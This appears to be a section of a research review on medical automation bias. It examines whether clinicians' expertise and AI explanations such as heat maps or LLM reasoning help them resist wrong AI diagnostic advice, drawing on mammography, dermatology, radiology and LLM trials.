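Expertise seems to reduce automation bias but not eliminate it. The protection appears to come mainly from skill at the specific task, and less from general medical training or years in practice. The most useful experiments on this question tested clinicians who, unlike the PCPs in Study 2, were often right without AI, so wrong advice had room to lower their accuracy.

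### Early experiments on skin lesions and chest X-rays

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl et al., 2020) found that good AI support helped the least experienced clinicians most, but faulty AI misled clinicians at every level, including experts.

A 2021 pilot study, *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, tested 50 general practitioners (GPs), who do much the same job as PCPs. The GPs judged skin lesions before and after seeing the output of a fictitious AI. On everyday cases where the AI was right, the share of correct diagnoses rose from 73.6% to 86.8%. Where it was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and that of correct management plans by 29, while the GPs' confidence rose by 5.7 points.

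These GPs are the closest match to the PCPs in Study 2, because both groups were generalists diagnosing skin lesions. The GPs' accuracy fell by 24 points, so they must have diagnosed at least 24% of those cases correctly beforehand, about twice the PCPs' unaided average of 11.5%. The experiments used different lesions and AI systems, but the contrast fits the suspicion that the PCPs seemed resistant because they had little accuracy to lose.

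Gaube and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested whether physicians defer to machines in particular. Radiologists and less specialised physicians diagnosed chest X-rays using advice that was sometimes wrong. Human experts had produced all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. As Sánchez summarises the result, wrong advice reduced accuracy by a similar amount whether or not it was labelled as AI. The radiologists rated the advice as poorer when it had the AI label, so physicians can express distrust of an AI and still be misled by its wrong advice. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a more general tendency to accept advice, whether it comes from an AI or a colleague.

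### Mammograms with a simulated AI

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on whether experience protects physicians from wrong advice. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category from BI-RADS, a standard system for classifying findings in breast images. The category helps doctors decide whether a woman needs more tests.

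The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 (30%) were wrong. The table combines the accuracy figures with each group's average experience, as given in Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

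| Radiologists | Average experience with mammography | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| 5 very experienced | 129.6 months | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

In the first row, 80% is the radiologists' accuracy with right advice and 20% is their accuracy with wrong advice. Nobody read the mammograms without AI, a limitation that Dratsch and colleagues acknowledge, so part of the gap is the help that right advice gave. A radiologist who would have been right half the time alone could have gained 30 points from right advice and lost 30 from wrong advice. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) suggests that wrong advice caused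 the whole gap by stating that accuracy "fell to less than 20%".

The gap is still informative. Let *u* be a group's unaided accuracy, *a* its rate of accepting right advice and *s* its rate of switching to wrong advice. If the mammograms with right and wrong suggestions were equally difficult, then

gap = (1 − *u*) × *a* + *u* × *s*.

This is a weighted average of the two rates, so it measures how much a group depended on the AI overall. The five very experienced radiologists depended on it much less than the inexperienced ones, at about 37% compared with 60%, but they still depended on it after a decade of mammography. Their result is close to the 34.5-point gap for the lay people in Study 1 who read LLM explanations. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, since choosing among several BI-RADS categories leaves more room for doubt than choosing between melanoma and a mole.

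Separating skill from reliance requires an assumption about how often each group accepted right and wrong advice. If the two rates were equal, each would match the gap between the group's accuracy under right and wrong advice, and unaided accuracy would be about 49% for the inexperienced radiologists, 57% for the moderately experienced and 72% for the very experienced. On these estimates, the very experienced started with more right answers, which alone would have raised accuracy under wrong advice from about 20%, the inexperienced group's level, to 29%. They also gave up a smaller share of those answers, which accounts for the rest of the rise to 45.5%.

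The same assumption suggests that the inexperienced radiologists were sensible to follow the AI, which was right on 70% of the 40 test mammograms. When *a* and *s* are equal, the average gain from the AI is *a* times the AI's accuracy minus the user's. This is about 12 points for the inexperienced radiologists and slightly less than zero for the very experienced ones. The group with the largest automation bias by the usual measure therefore also had the best reason to rely on the AI. They seem to have known this, since they gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of nine out of 10 and their own skill a median rating of two.

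Inexperienced radiologists were also significantly more likely than the other two groups to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category. Their average bias score was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. Errors in this direction tend to send healthy women for needless tests, which is less dangerous than overlooking a cancer because the AI did.

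### Newer experiments on mammograms

In 2026, a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham studied missed cancers using a commercial AI that marked suspicious regions on mammograms. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, 10 mammogram readers judged 60 cases alone and again with the AI six weeks later, while cameras tracked their eyes. The AI missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14, so it was wrong on 47% of the cases.

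On cancers that the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. These readers worked in the UK's breast-screening programme, so they were practised at this task. They also looked at the images slightly less often and more briefly. The absence of AI marks on a mammogram seems to have reassured them, which makes this an error of omission.

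Some of the fall may have a different cause. The readers became better at clearing healthy breasts that the AI wrongly marked, with specificity rising from 21% to 39%. They may have recalled fewer women for tests in the second round whatever the AI showed, which would also lower the number of cancers caught. The scores attached to the AI's marks could have contributed too, because a low score may have reassured a reader who was already suspicious. In one normal case, six of the 10 readers saw something worth recalling when they worked alone, but only two did with the AI, although it had marked three regions with scores of 35% or less. Comparing the change on the cancers the AI missed with the change on the 26 it marked would help to separate these explanations.

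Another 2026 experiment, led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, compared levels of experience directly. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, first alone and later with AI. In 30% of cases, the researchers shifted the AI's recommendation by one category, an error small enough to be plausible. On the remaining cases, the radiologists' unaided accuracy was 86.2%.

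When the AI's recommendation appeared first, the radiologists followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). The least experienced followed it in 41.7% of their readings and the most experienced in 30.0%. This difference is in the same direction as Dratsch and colleagues' result, but each experience level had only two radiologists, who made 60 of these readings between them. One unusually trusting radiologist could have produced the difference of seven readings.

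### Advice from language models

In experiments with LLMs, physicians get a written case instead of an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

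Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical resources. One group received unmodified recommendations, while the other's contained deliberate errors in three cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

Three physicians who did not know the group assignments scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unmodified advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with unmodified advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

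These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, the difference on those with errors was about 28 points for the overall score and 37 for the first-choice diagnosis. But the errors could have affected the other cases, for example by making physicians who noticed a mistake distrust good advice.

In the trial, a medical degree and a course on LLMs did not prevent harm from wrong advice. Sánchez points out that no untrained physicians took part, so the trial cannot show whether the course helped. No group worked without ChatGPT either, so the difference combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of right advice, as with the mammograms.

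An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), also described by Sánchez, suggests that the lost help may have been small. Its 50 physicians scored 76% on complex cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. But those physicians had to query the model themselves, whereas Qazi and colleagues supplied finished recommendations, which may be easier to use.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up trial by the same team, gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. The half who also saw warning cues about how reliable the advice was scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). AI training had therefore left room for improvement with a newer model too. The difference is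 an average over all participants, so it does not show whether wrong advice affected experienced physicians less.

Wrong advice can also change how physicians manage a patient even when it doesn't change their diagnosis. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology trainees read breast images alongside misleading risk estimates from an LLM. Their BI-RADS accuracy did not fall significantly, but their management decisions got significantly worse. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the right BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's management to match the false estimate. Experiments that score only diagnoses, as most of those above do, would not detect this effect.

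### Which kind of expertise helps?

A general medical education, skill at a particular task and years in practice are hard to separate because they usually go together, as they do in a radiologist with 11 years of mammography.

The case that general medical training protects physicians is the weakest, mainly because few experiments can test it. Every physician in the trials above had this training, and wrong advice still affected them.

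*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of medical education, cites a simulated experiment with a more varied sample of 223 healthcare professionals, from *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026). According to the review, wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below baseline, while correct ones increased the probability of an accurate decision "by a factor of ten".

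That last figure is probably a change in odds, because a probability can grow tenfold only from a baseline of 10% or less. A tenfold increase in odds would raise someone's accuracy from 60% to about 94%. The comparison with a baseline makes this stronger evidence of harm than the difference between right and wrong advice alone, but the overall result does not show who was most susceptible. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 paper from the same research group, which found that non-specialists and junior trainees agreed with wrong AI output more often.

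Skill at the specific task has the best evidence of protecting physicians. Dratsch and colleagues grouped radiologists by their experience with mammography in particular, and the very experienced group depended least on the AI. This makes sense because physicians who know a task well get more cases right alone, need advice less, and know what to look for when they check it.

Formal qualifications may indicate diagnostic skill better than work experience does. In *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, health professionals looked for skin damage from moisture in photographs of chronic wounds. Those with a relevant formal qualification were significantly more accurate, as were those who were confident in their diagnoses, but work experience made no significant difference. This suggests that years of experience are a poor substitute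 for a direct test of skill. The participants worked without AI advice, so the study doesn't show whether skill helps professionals resist a wrong suggestion.

The mammography results are similar. Radiologists with 13 months of experience resisted wrong advice only slightly better than those with five. In Study 2, resistance also did not rise steadily with physicians' years of experience.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images, giving a diagnosis before and after they saw the AI's. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of these assessments.

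| Clinicians | Initial disagreements with the AI | Accepted the AI's diagnosis | Right in the end after rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors of otology (ear medicine) | 76 | 65.8% | 11 of 26 (42%) |
| Senior residents | 187 | 84.0% | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| Junior residents | 236 | 79.7% | 8 of 48 (17%) |

The professors deferred to the AI least often, but senior residents deferred slightly more often than junior ones, so deference did not fall steadily with seniority. The professors were not especially good at choosing when to resist, since they were wrong more often than right after rejecting the AI's diagnosis. This AI was usually correct, and when clinicians of all levels accepted its advice, they reached the right diagnosis 95.9% of the time. The professors' greater independence therefore preserved some right answers but lost others.

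After the AI disagreed with them, the ear clinicians as a group abandoned 13 right answers and kept between 19 and 33, so their switching rate *s* was roughly 28% to 41%. The physicians whom Chanda and colleagues tested with a dermatology LLM had a rate of 35.4%, well within that range. Overall, the ear clinicians corrected 384 errors after seeing the AI's diagnosis and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones.

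Physicians' skill may decline as they use AI. Sánchez describes an observational study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months after. A change in the mix of patients could explain part of the difference. If the decline is real, physicians who use AI every day could lose some of the skill that would help them notice its errors.

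### Task difficulty and early trust

Physicians probably defer to AI more readily on difficult cases, because they are less sure of their own answer and find the AI's answer harder to check. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, describes a pathology experiment in which AI improved the readers' overall performance but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases.

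Difficulty also changes how much harm an experiment can detect, because wrong advice can lower a physician's accuracy only on cases she would have got right alone. In an invented example, a physician gets 95% of easy cases right alone and gives up one in 10 of those correct answers after wrong advice, so her accuracy falls by 9.5 points. On moderately difficult cases she gets 70% right and gives up four in 10, so it falls by 28 points. On very hard cases she gets 10% right and gives up six in 10, so it falls by only 6 points, the smallest drop, even though she is most suggestible on these cases.

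The same arithmetic may explain much of the difference between the mammography experiments and Study 2. It also makes it harder to compare experts and novices, because the same image can be easy for an expert and nearly impossible for a novice. A fair test would choose cases for each group based on its accuracy without AI.

An AI's early record can matter as much as difficulty. Dratsch and colleagues began with 10 correct suggestions, then gave radiologists suggestions that were right 70% of the time. Sánchez notes that the first 10 established the system's credibility. Suppose a radiologist initially thought the AI was equally likely to be 70% or 95% accurate, and could tell that all 10 suggestions were right. An AI that is 70% accurate gets 10 in a row right about 3% of the time, compared with 60% for one that is 95% accurate, so she should now be about 95% sure that she has the better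 AI.

The AI's first suggestions were correct, so a radiologist would have had good reason to trust it, but that trust would also have made the later errors more persuasive. The least experienced radiologists were probably the most vulnerable, because they were the least able to notice that the AI had got worse. A hospital could create the same problem by testing software on typical cases and then using it on unusual ones. Because every radiologist saw the correct suggestions first, we cannot tell from this experiment how much those suggestions contributed to the influence of the later errors. Researchers could measure this by giving half of the participants a mixture of right and wrong suggestions from the start.

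All of these experiments, except perhaps the ear study, contained more AI errors than radiologists would expect from good software in a clinic. Rarer errors would mislead physicians less often, but physicians also trust a system more when it is nearly always right, so they might follow a larger share of its remaining errors.

Physicians who sometimes follow wrong AI advice can still perform better with AI overall. Sánchez reports on MASAI, a Swedish screening trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cancers diagnosed between screenings were no more common. The radiologists may still have followed some of the AI's errors, but not often enough to cancel the gain in detection.

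## Do explanations help users catch a wrong AI, and why might they persuade instead?

Developers add explanations partly to help users catch the AI's errors. In experiments so far, explanations have usually increased trust in the AI, and some have led physicians to follow more of its correct advice. There is little evidence that explanations make physicians better at rejecting wrong advice.

Only experiments that include some wrong advice can test whether explanations help users notice errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct advice, so its positive result cannot show whether they do.

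### Heat maps and a deliberately biased AI

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) deliberately made some of the AI's advice wrong. They asked hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly cannot take in enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They could check the AI against each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, whereas the participants in Xu and colleagues' study saw only a photograph.

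Each clinician saw six AI predictions, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). Half came from a standard model and half from one the researchers had deliberately biased. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw the predictions with explanations (heat maps on the X-ray) and 231 saw them without.

| AI model | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
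|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy a lot. Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians struggle to spot biases in AI diagnostic model despite explanatory data* describes the drop in accuracy with the biased model as significant even when clinicians had explanations. Heat maps reduced the drop by about two percentage points, but this difference was not significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The best estimate is that they prevented about a fifth of the drop, but the data are compatible with anything from making it slightly larger to preventing nearly two thirds of it. Healthcare IT News' *JAMA research* quotes the researchers' conclusion that the explanations "did not help clinicians recognize systematically biased AI models".

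Sarah Jabbour says in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. In an invented example, a model has learned to predict pneumonia whenever the patient is very old, and its heat map highlights the ribs and spine. Because pneumonia is in the lungs, the heat map is a clue that the model is using the wrong evidence. But a clinician who believes that AI can detect patterns invisible to doctors may assume that the model has found such a pattern. If the heat map happened to highlight the lungs instead, it would give the clinician no sign of the problem.

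The heat maps do not seem to have made the biased advice more convincing, since accuracy did not fall further when they were shown. The wrong prediction itself caused most of the drop in accuracy, as it did for the lay people in Study 1.

### Other explanations of medical images

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated AI explanations. Of the 33 studies that explicitly measured trust or confidence, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations make clinicians less likely to accept the AI's errors. Two had positive results, two had negative results, one was mixed and one found no effect.

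The review also counts 23 of 34 studies as showing that explanations improved clinical decisions, but this count is too high. One of those 23 is an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The 0.8-point gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. Of the decisions that neurosurgeons changed because of the explanations, 31% were changed for the worse.

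Heat maps and similar methods appeared in 37 of the 51 studies. Clinicians tended to like them, but the larger and better-designed experiments found little benefit:

- In a breast cancer experiment with 28 clinicians, adding more explanatory detail lowered accuracy compared with the simplest AI output.
- In an emergency department, 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses when they saw an AI's predictions and heat maps for real patients' chest X-rays.
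- In an experiment with 92 radiologists, heat maps did not reduce overreliance on wrong suggestions, even when the researchers added numerical descriptions of the image. Ud Din and colleagues left this one out of their main analysis because its designers had made the explanations by hand.

Example-based explanations did better in the review, although only 11 studies tested them. Some are counterfactuals, altered versions of the image that the model would have classified differently. If small changes to a mole's border turn the model's answer from "melanoma" to "nevus", the user learns that the answer depends on the border. In a trial with 118 participants, counterfactuals produced more trust and satisfaction than two kinds of heat map. But the participants were not experts, and trust and satisfaction don't show that they caught more errors.

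The two experiments with positive safety results had only 10 and 16 clinicians, and both made them weigh contrasting evidence or similar cases. In Study 1, however, all the similar images had the label the AI predicted, and showing them was not significantly better than showing the prediction alone. Examples may help only if some of them are evidence against the AI's prediction.

Six studies tested explanations built from medical concepts, such as anatomical landmarks. Three small studies of prostate scans suggest such explanations can be more useful than heat maps. In two of them, with 10 radiologists each, heat maps either did not improve lesion detection or got poor ratings from the radiologists, partly because the maps marked the wrong places. In the third, seven radiologists understood and trusted concept-based explanations and scored the scans more accurately.

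The typical study in the review was small, with a median of 10 clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias. There is still reason to doubt that heat maps prevent errors, because the larger experiments had consistent results, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that examples or concepts prevent them.

### Three kinds of LLM advice for radiologists

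Unlike a heat map, an LLM can give reasons in words. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether the form of those reasons matters. They recruited 101 US radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, and gave each the same 20 teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case included about 55 words on the patient and one or two CT or MRI scans. The radiologists typed in their diagnoses.

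The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without AI and the rest to one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4:

- a single diagnosis with little or no reasoning, about 63 words long (24 radiologists)
- a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, about 209 words long (30 radiologists)
- step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis, about 189 words long (23 radiologists).

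| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (95% confidence interval) | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first entry, 80% for all five | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

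The ranges in the last two columns come from separate results for advice with right and wrong explanations. For the list, "followed" means the radiologist gave its first entry as the diagnosis.

Average accuracy was highest with step-by-step reasoning, 7.2 points above the single diagnosis (p = 0.040) and 9.7 points above the list (p = 0.004). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the LLM's errors.

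Their own figures do not support this when step-by-step reasoning is compared with a single diagnosis. Given the group sizes, radiologists followed wrong advice in about 34 of 120 answers (28%) with the single diagnosis and 28 of 92 (30%) with the reasoning. The reasoning looks protective only in comparison with the list, which radiologists followed far more often when its first entry was wrong. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 did not make the same errors in every format, but it does not suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists catch errors they would have missed with a single diagnosis.

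The gain from step-by-step reasoning seems to have come from correct advice. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. That one extra case could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points gained. Radiologists also followed correct advice somewhat more often when it came with step-by-step reasoning.

They followed the AI's correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the reasoning was wrong and 90.8% of the time when it was right. If they had been relying on checking the reasoning, flawed reasoning should have made them less likely to follow a diagnosis. This makes checking a less likely explanation for the gain, but it does not prove that they ignored the reasoning, because they may have recognised a correct diagnosis without needing it, and the cases differed.

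Spitzer and colleagues tried to hold the advice constant by analysing only cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Accuracy on these cases was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the single diagnosis, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant effect. The percentages are consistent with a subset of only eight cases, and accuracy this high suggests that GPT-4 was right on all of them. If so, this analysis does not test whether explanations help users catch errors. In a statistical model that used all the cases and adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning still outperformed the single diagnosis (p = 0.016).

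The list did badly, which is surprising because physicians are trained to consider several diagnoses. Its first entry was wrong in seven cases, and in three of those the right diagnosis was second. Radiologists answered with the wrong first entry at least 63% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can look like a complete set and discourage people from thinking of others. This might explain why radiologists did not look beyond the list, but not why they so often chose its first entry over the others.

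### Why did LLM text help radiologists more than PCPs?

The PCPs in Study 2 seemed to gain less from LLM explanations than from the prediction alone, whereas the radiologists gained more from step-by-step reasoning than from a single diagnosis. These results may be compatible, because a benefit of one to four points would fit both confidence intervals. The PCPs' interval extends to a benefit of 4.4 points, and the radiologists' runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points.

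If the difference is real, it could come from how the text was produced. For the radiologists, GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning before giving a diagnosis, which made its diagnoses slightly more accurate. In Study 2, GPT-4V only justified another model's diagnosis, so its text could not make that diagnosis more accurate.

The radiologists were also much better at their task than the PCPs were at theirs. GPT-4 alone was right on 80% of cases and outperformed every group. Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning followed at least 90.8% of its right diagnoses, so they must have scored between 73% and 80%. Subtracting the 12.2-point gain puts their unaided accuracy at roughly 60% to 68%, compared with 11.5% for the PCPs. A radiologist who reads that a scan shows a blocked artery can look for the blockage and probably recognise it, whereas a PCP who reads that a rash has the features of cutaneous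 T-cell lymphoma may never have seen a case.

The radiologists also had a short patient history and saw the advice before answering, whereas the gains Xu and colleagues report were for PCPs who had already committed to a diagnosis. An experimenter could test whether the source of the text matters by showing radiologists the same diagnosis with either the reasoning that produced it or a justification written afterwards.

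### Explanations modelled on dermatologists' reasoning

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built the explanation into the classifier. Their system looks for features that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns or white lines, and calls a lesion melanoma if it finds at least two signs of melanoma. It then names the features it found and outlines them on the image for the dermatologist.

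In one experiment, 116 clinicians diagnosed images of melanomas and nevi in three phases. Their balanced accuracy was 66.2% alone, 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis, and 73.2% with both the diagnosis and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). Compared with the AI's diagnosis alone, the explanations raised clinicians' confidence by about 12% and their trust in the AI by about 18%.

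Clinicians agreed with the AI's wrong diagnoses 63.0% of the time without explanations and 67.9% of the time with them. The 4.8-point increase was not significant. Its confidence interval runs from −1.2 to 10.9 points, so at best the explanations reduced agreement with wrong diagnoses by about one point. This is quite strong evidence that the explanations did not help these clinicians catch errors, even though the researchers had designed them for dermatologists to check.

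The extra trust also varied little with how reliable the predictions were. In the phase with explanations, clinicians could see the system's confidence, yet their trust averaged 6.95 for high-confidence predictions and 6.96 for low-confidence ones.

In a later experiment, explanations did improve accuracy. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists as they diagnosed 16 images with an improved version of the system. Balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with the explanation as well (p = 0.013). The researchers suggest that showing only the system's highest-confidence explanation helped, because the earlier version may have given clinicians too much to read. They had also stopped asking participants to rate their confidence and trust after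 each image.

The gain of 2.8 points is less than half an image per dermatologist, and the order of the phases could account for it. Every dermatologist first saw the images with only the AI's diagnosis, then saw the same images with explanations at least two weeks later. The researchers cite evidence that physicians rarely remember medical images, but the dermatologists may still have improved with practice. Reversing the order for half of them would have separated the effect of the explanations from the effect of order.

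### How an explanation might persuade

Readers may accept fluent text easily because they take good writing as a sign of a good answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested LLM answers to factual questions in an experiment with 308 people. Explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or when the answer came with sources.

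Readers therefore pay some attention to content. They can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject, but a short, one-sided justification like GPT-4V's may contain none. This fits the finding in Study 1 that poor LLM text still persuaded lay users. It fits the radiologists' results less well, because they followed wrong advice no more often with 189 words of reasoning than with 63.

Explanations can persuade without fluent prose. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people AI advice on judging the sentiment of reviews and on answering questions from a law school admission test. For the reviews, the explanations highlighted words in the text. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct, and people were no more accurate than when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

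Highlighting may persuade by directing attention. A person who reads that a mole has an irregular border will look at the border, and few moles have perfectly smooth ones. A slight notch that she would have ignored now looks like a symptom, and she pays less attention to the mole's even colour, which counts against melanoma. This form of confirmation bias could happen even when every statement in the explanation is true.

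The evidence for this mechanism is mostly indirect. In the 2024 experiment, Chanda and colleagues had clinicians select the features behind their own diagnoses before seeing any AI output. When clinician and AI agreed, trust was slightly higher if the AI named the same features (correlation 0.087). In a 2023 preprint, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.23 when both had diagnosed melanoma. People seem to trust explanations that match what they have already seen, but these correlations do not show that explanations change what they see. Asking clinicians to mark the features again after reading the explanation would test that directly.

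In another account, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. They ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve but the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. Overreliance also fell when a correct answer earned people more money.

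A simple formula shows how this works. If *p* is the probability that the AI is wrong, *d* the probability that checking would expose the error, and *V* the effort a user would spend to avoid one mistake, then

value of checking one case = *p* × *d* × *V*.

Suppose the AI is wrong on one case in six and avoiding a mistake is worth 30 minutes of effort. If reading an explanation exposes 80% of errors, checking is worthwhile as long as it takes less than four minutes. If it exposes only 10%, checking is worth just 30 seconds. With an AI that is wrong once in 50 cases, checking is worth only about 29 seconds even with the better explanation. The formula ignores the risk that checking leads the user to reject correct advice, which would lower these values.

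Mazes suit explanations unusually well because anyone can follow a highlighted route and see whether it runs into a wall, even if they could not have found the route themselves. Explanations of medical images can rarely be checked this way. Checking whether the uneven border on a mole indicates cancer takes much the same knowledge as diagnosing the mole without help, so the explanation saves little work. This would explain why heat maps have done so little to reduce overreliance, and why more detail sometimes made things worse. Ud Din and colleagues also describe an eye-tracking study in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe.

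If experts compare the AI's reasons with their own diagnosis, as Orson Xu argues, checking should take them less effort. In eye-tracking data from 2025, dermatologists fixed their gaze on more points per image when their diagnosis differed from the AI's than when it matched, both with explanations (22.7 and 16.7) and without (19.6 and 14.2). The result with explanations is consistent with Xu's argument, but because the difference was about as large without them, disagreement itself seems to prompt a closer look. Difficult images probably also cause both disagreement and longer inspection.

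Evidence that experts gain more from explanations is mixed. In the 2024 experiment, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the examination of skin through a magnifying device, gained slightly more (correlation 0.2), and those who rarely used it lost the most accuracy. The 2025 experiment found no such correlation, but it measured years in dermatology instead of use of dermoscopy. Among the radiologists, step-by-step reasoning had broadly similar effects at different levels of experience. Expertise therefore seems to help only if the explanation contains something an expert can recognise as wrong, and the biased AI's heat maps apparently did not.

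### Can an explanation justify a single diagnosis?

Some researchers think that explanations made after the fact cannot help users catch a wrong AI, even in principle. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made this case in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), before Marzyeh Ghassemi co-authored the experiments by Xu and colleagues. They argue that a heat map leaves users to supply the reason for a diagnosis, and that users will usually supply one that makes medical sense. That is no evidence that the model used the same reason, or that the diagnosis is right.

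As an example of the problem, Chanda and colleagues describe an AI that diagnoses melanoma based on the lower left part of a lesion. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature there will assume that the AI relied on it. But the same area might also contain a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark, which classifiers sometimes learn to associate with melanoma. If the area contains nothing suspicious, the dermatologist doesn't know what the diagnosis is based on.

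Ghassemi and colleagues would instead have developers test the model thoroughly, on data like its training data and on data from elsewhere. Physicians similarly rely on many drugs because trials show that they work, even when nobody fully understands how. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin also objects to explanations added afterwards, but for high-stakes decisions she favours models that people can understand directly.

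Defenders of explanations accept that testing is necessary but think it is not enough. Even if tests show that an AI is right on 83% of images, a physician can't know from them whether it is right about the image in front of her. Chanda and colleagues argue that an explanation can help if it names a recognised medical feature and shows where it is, because the physician can then look for that feature and build justified trust in the system. Their classifier also diagnoses melanoma from the features it detects, so its explanation gives the features it used rather than a justification constructed afterwards.

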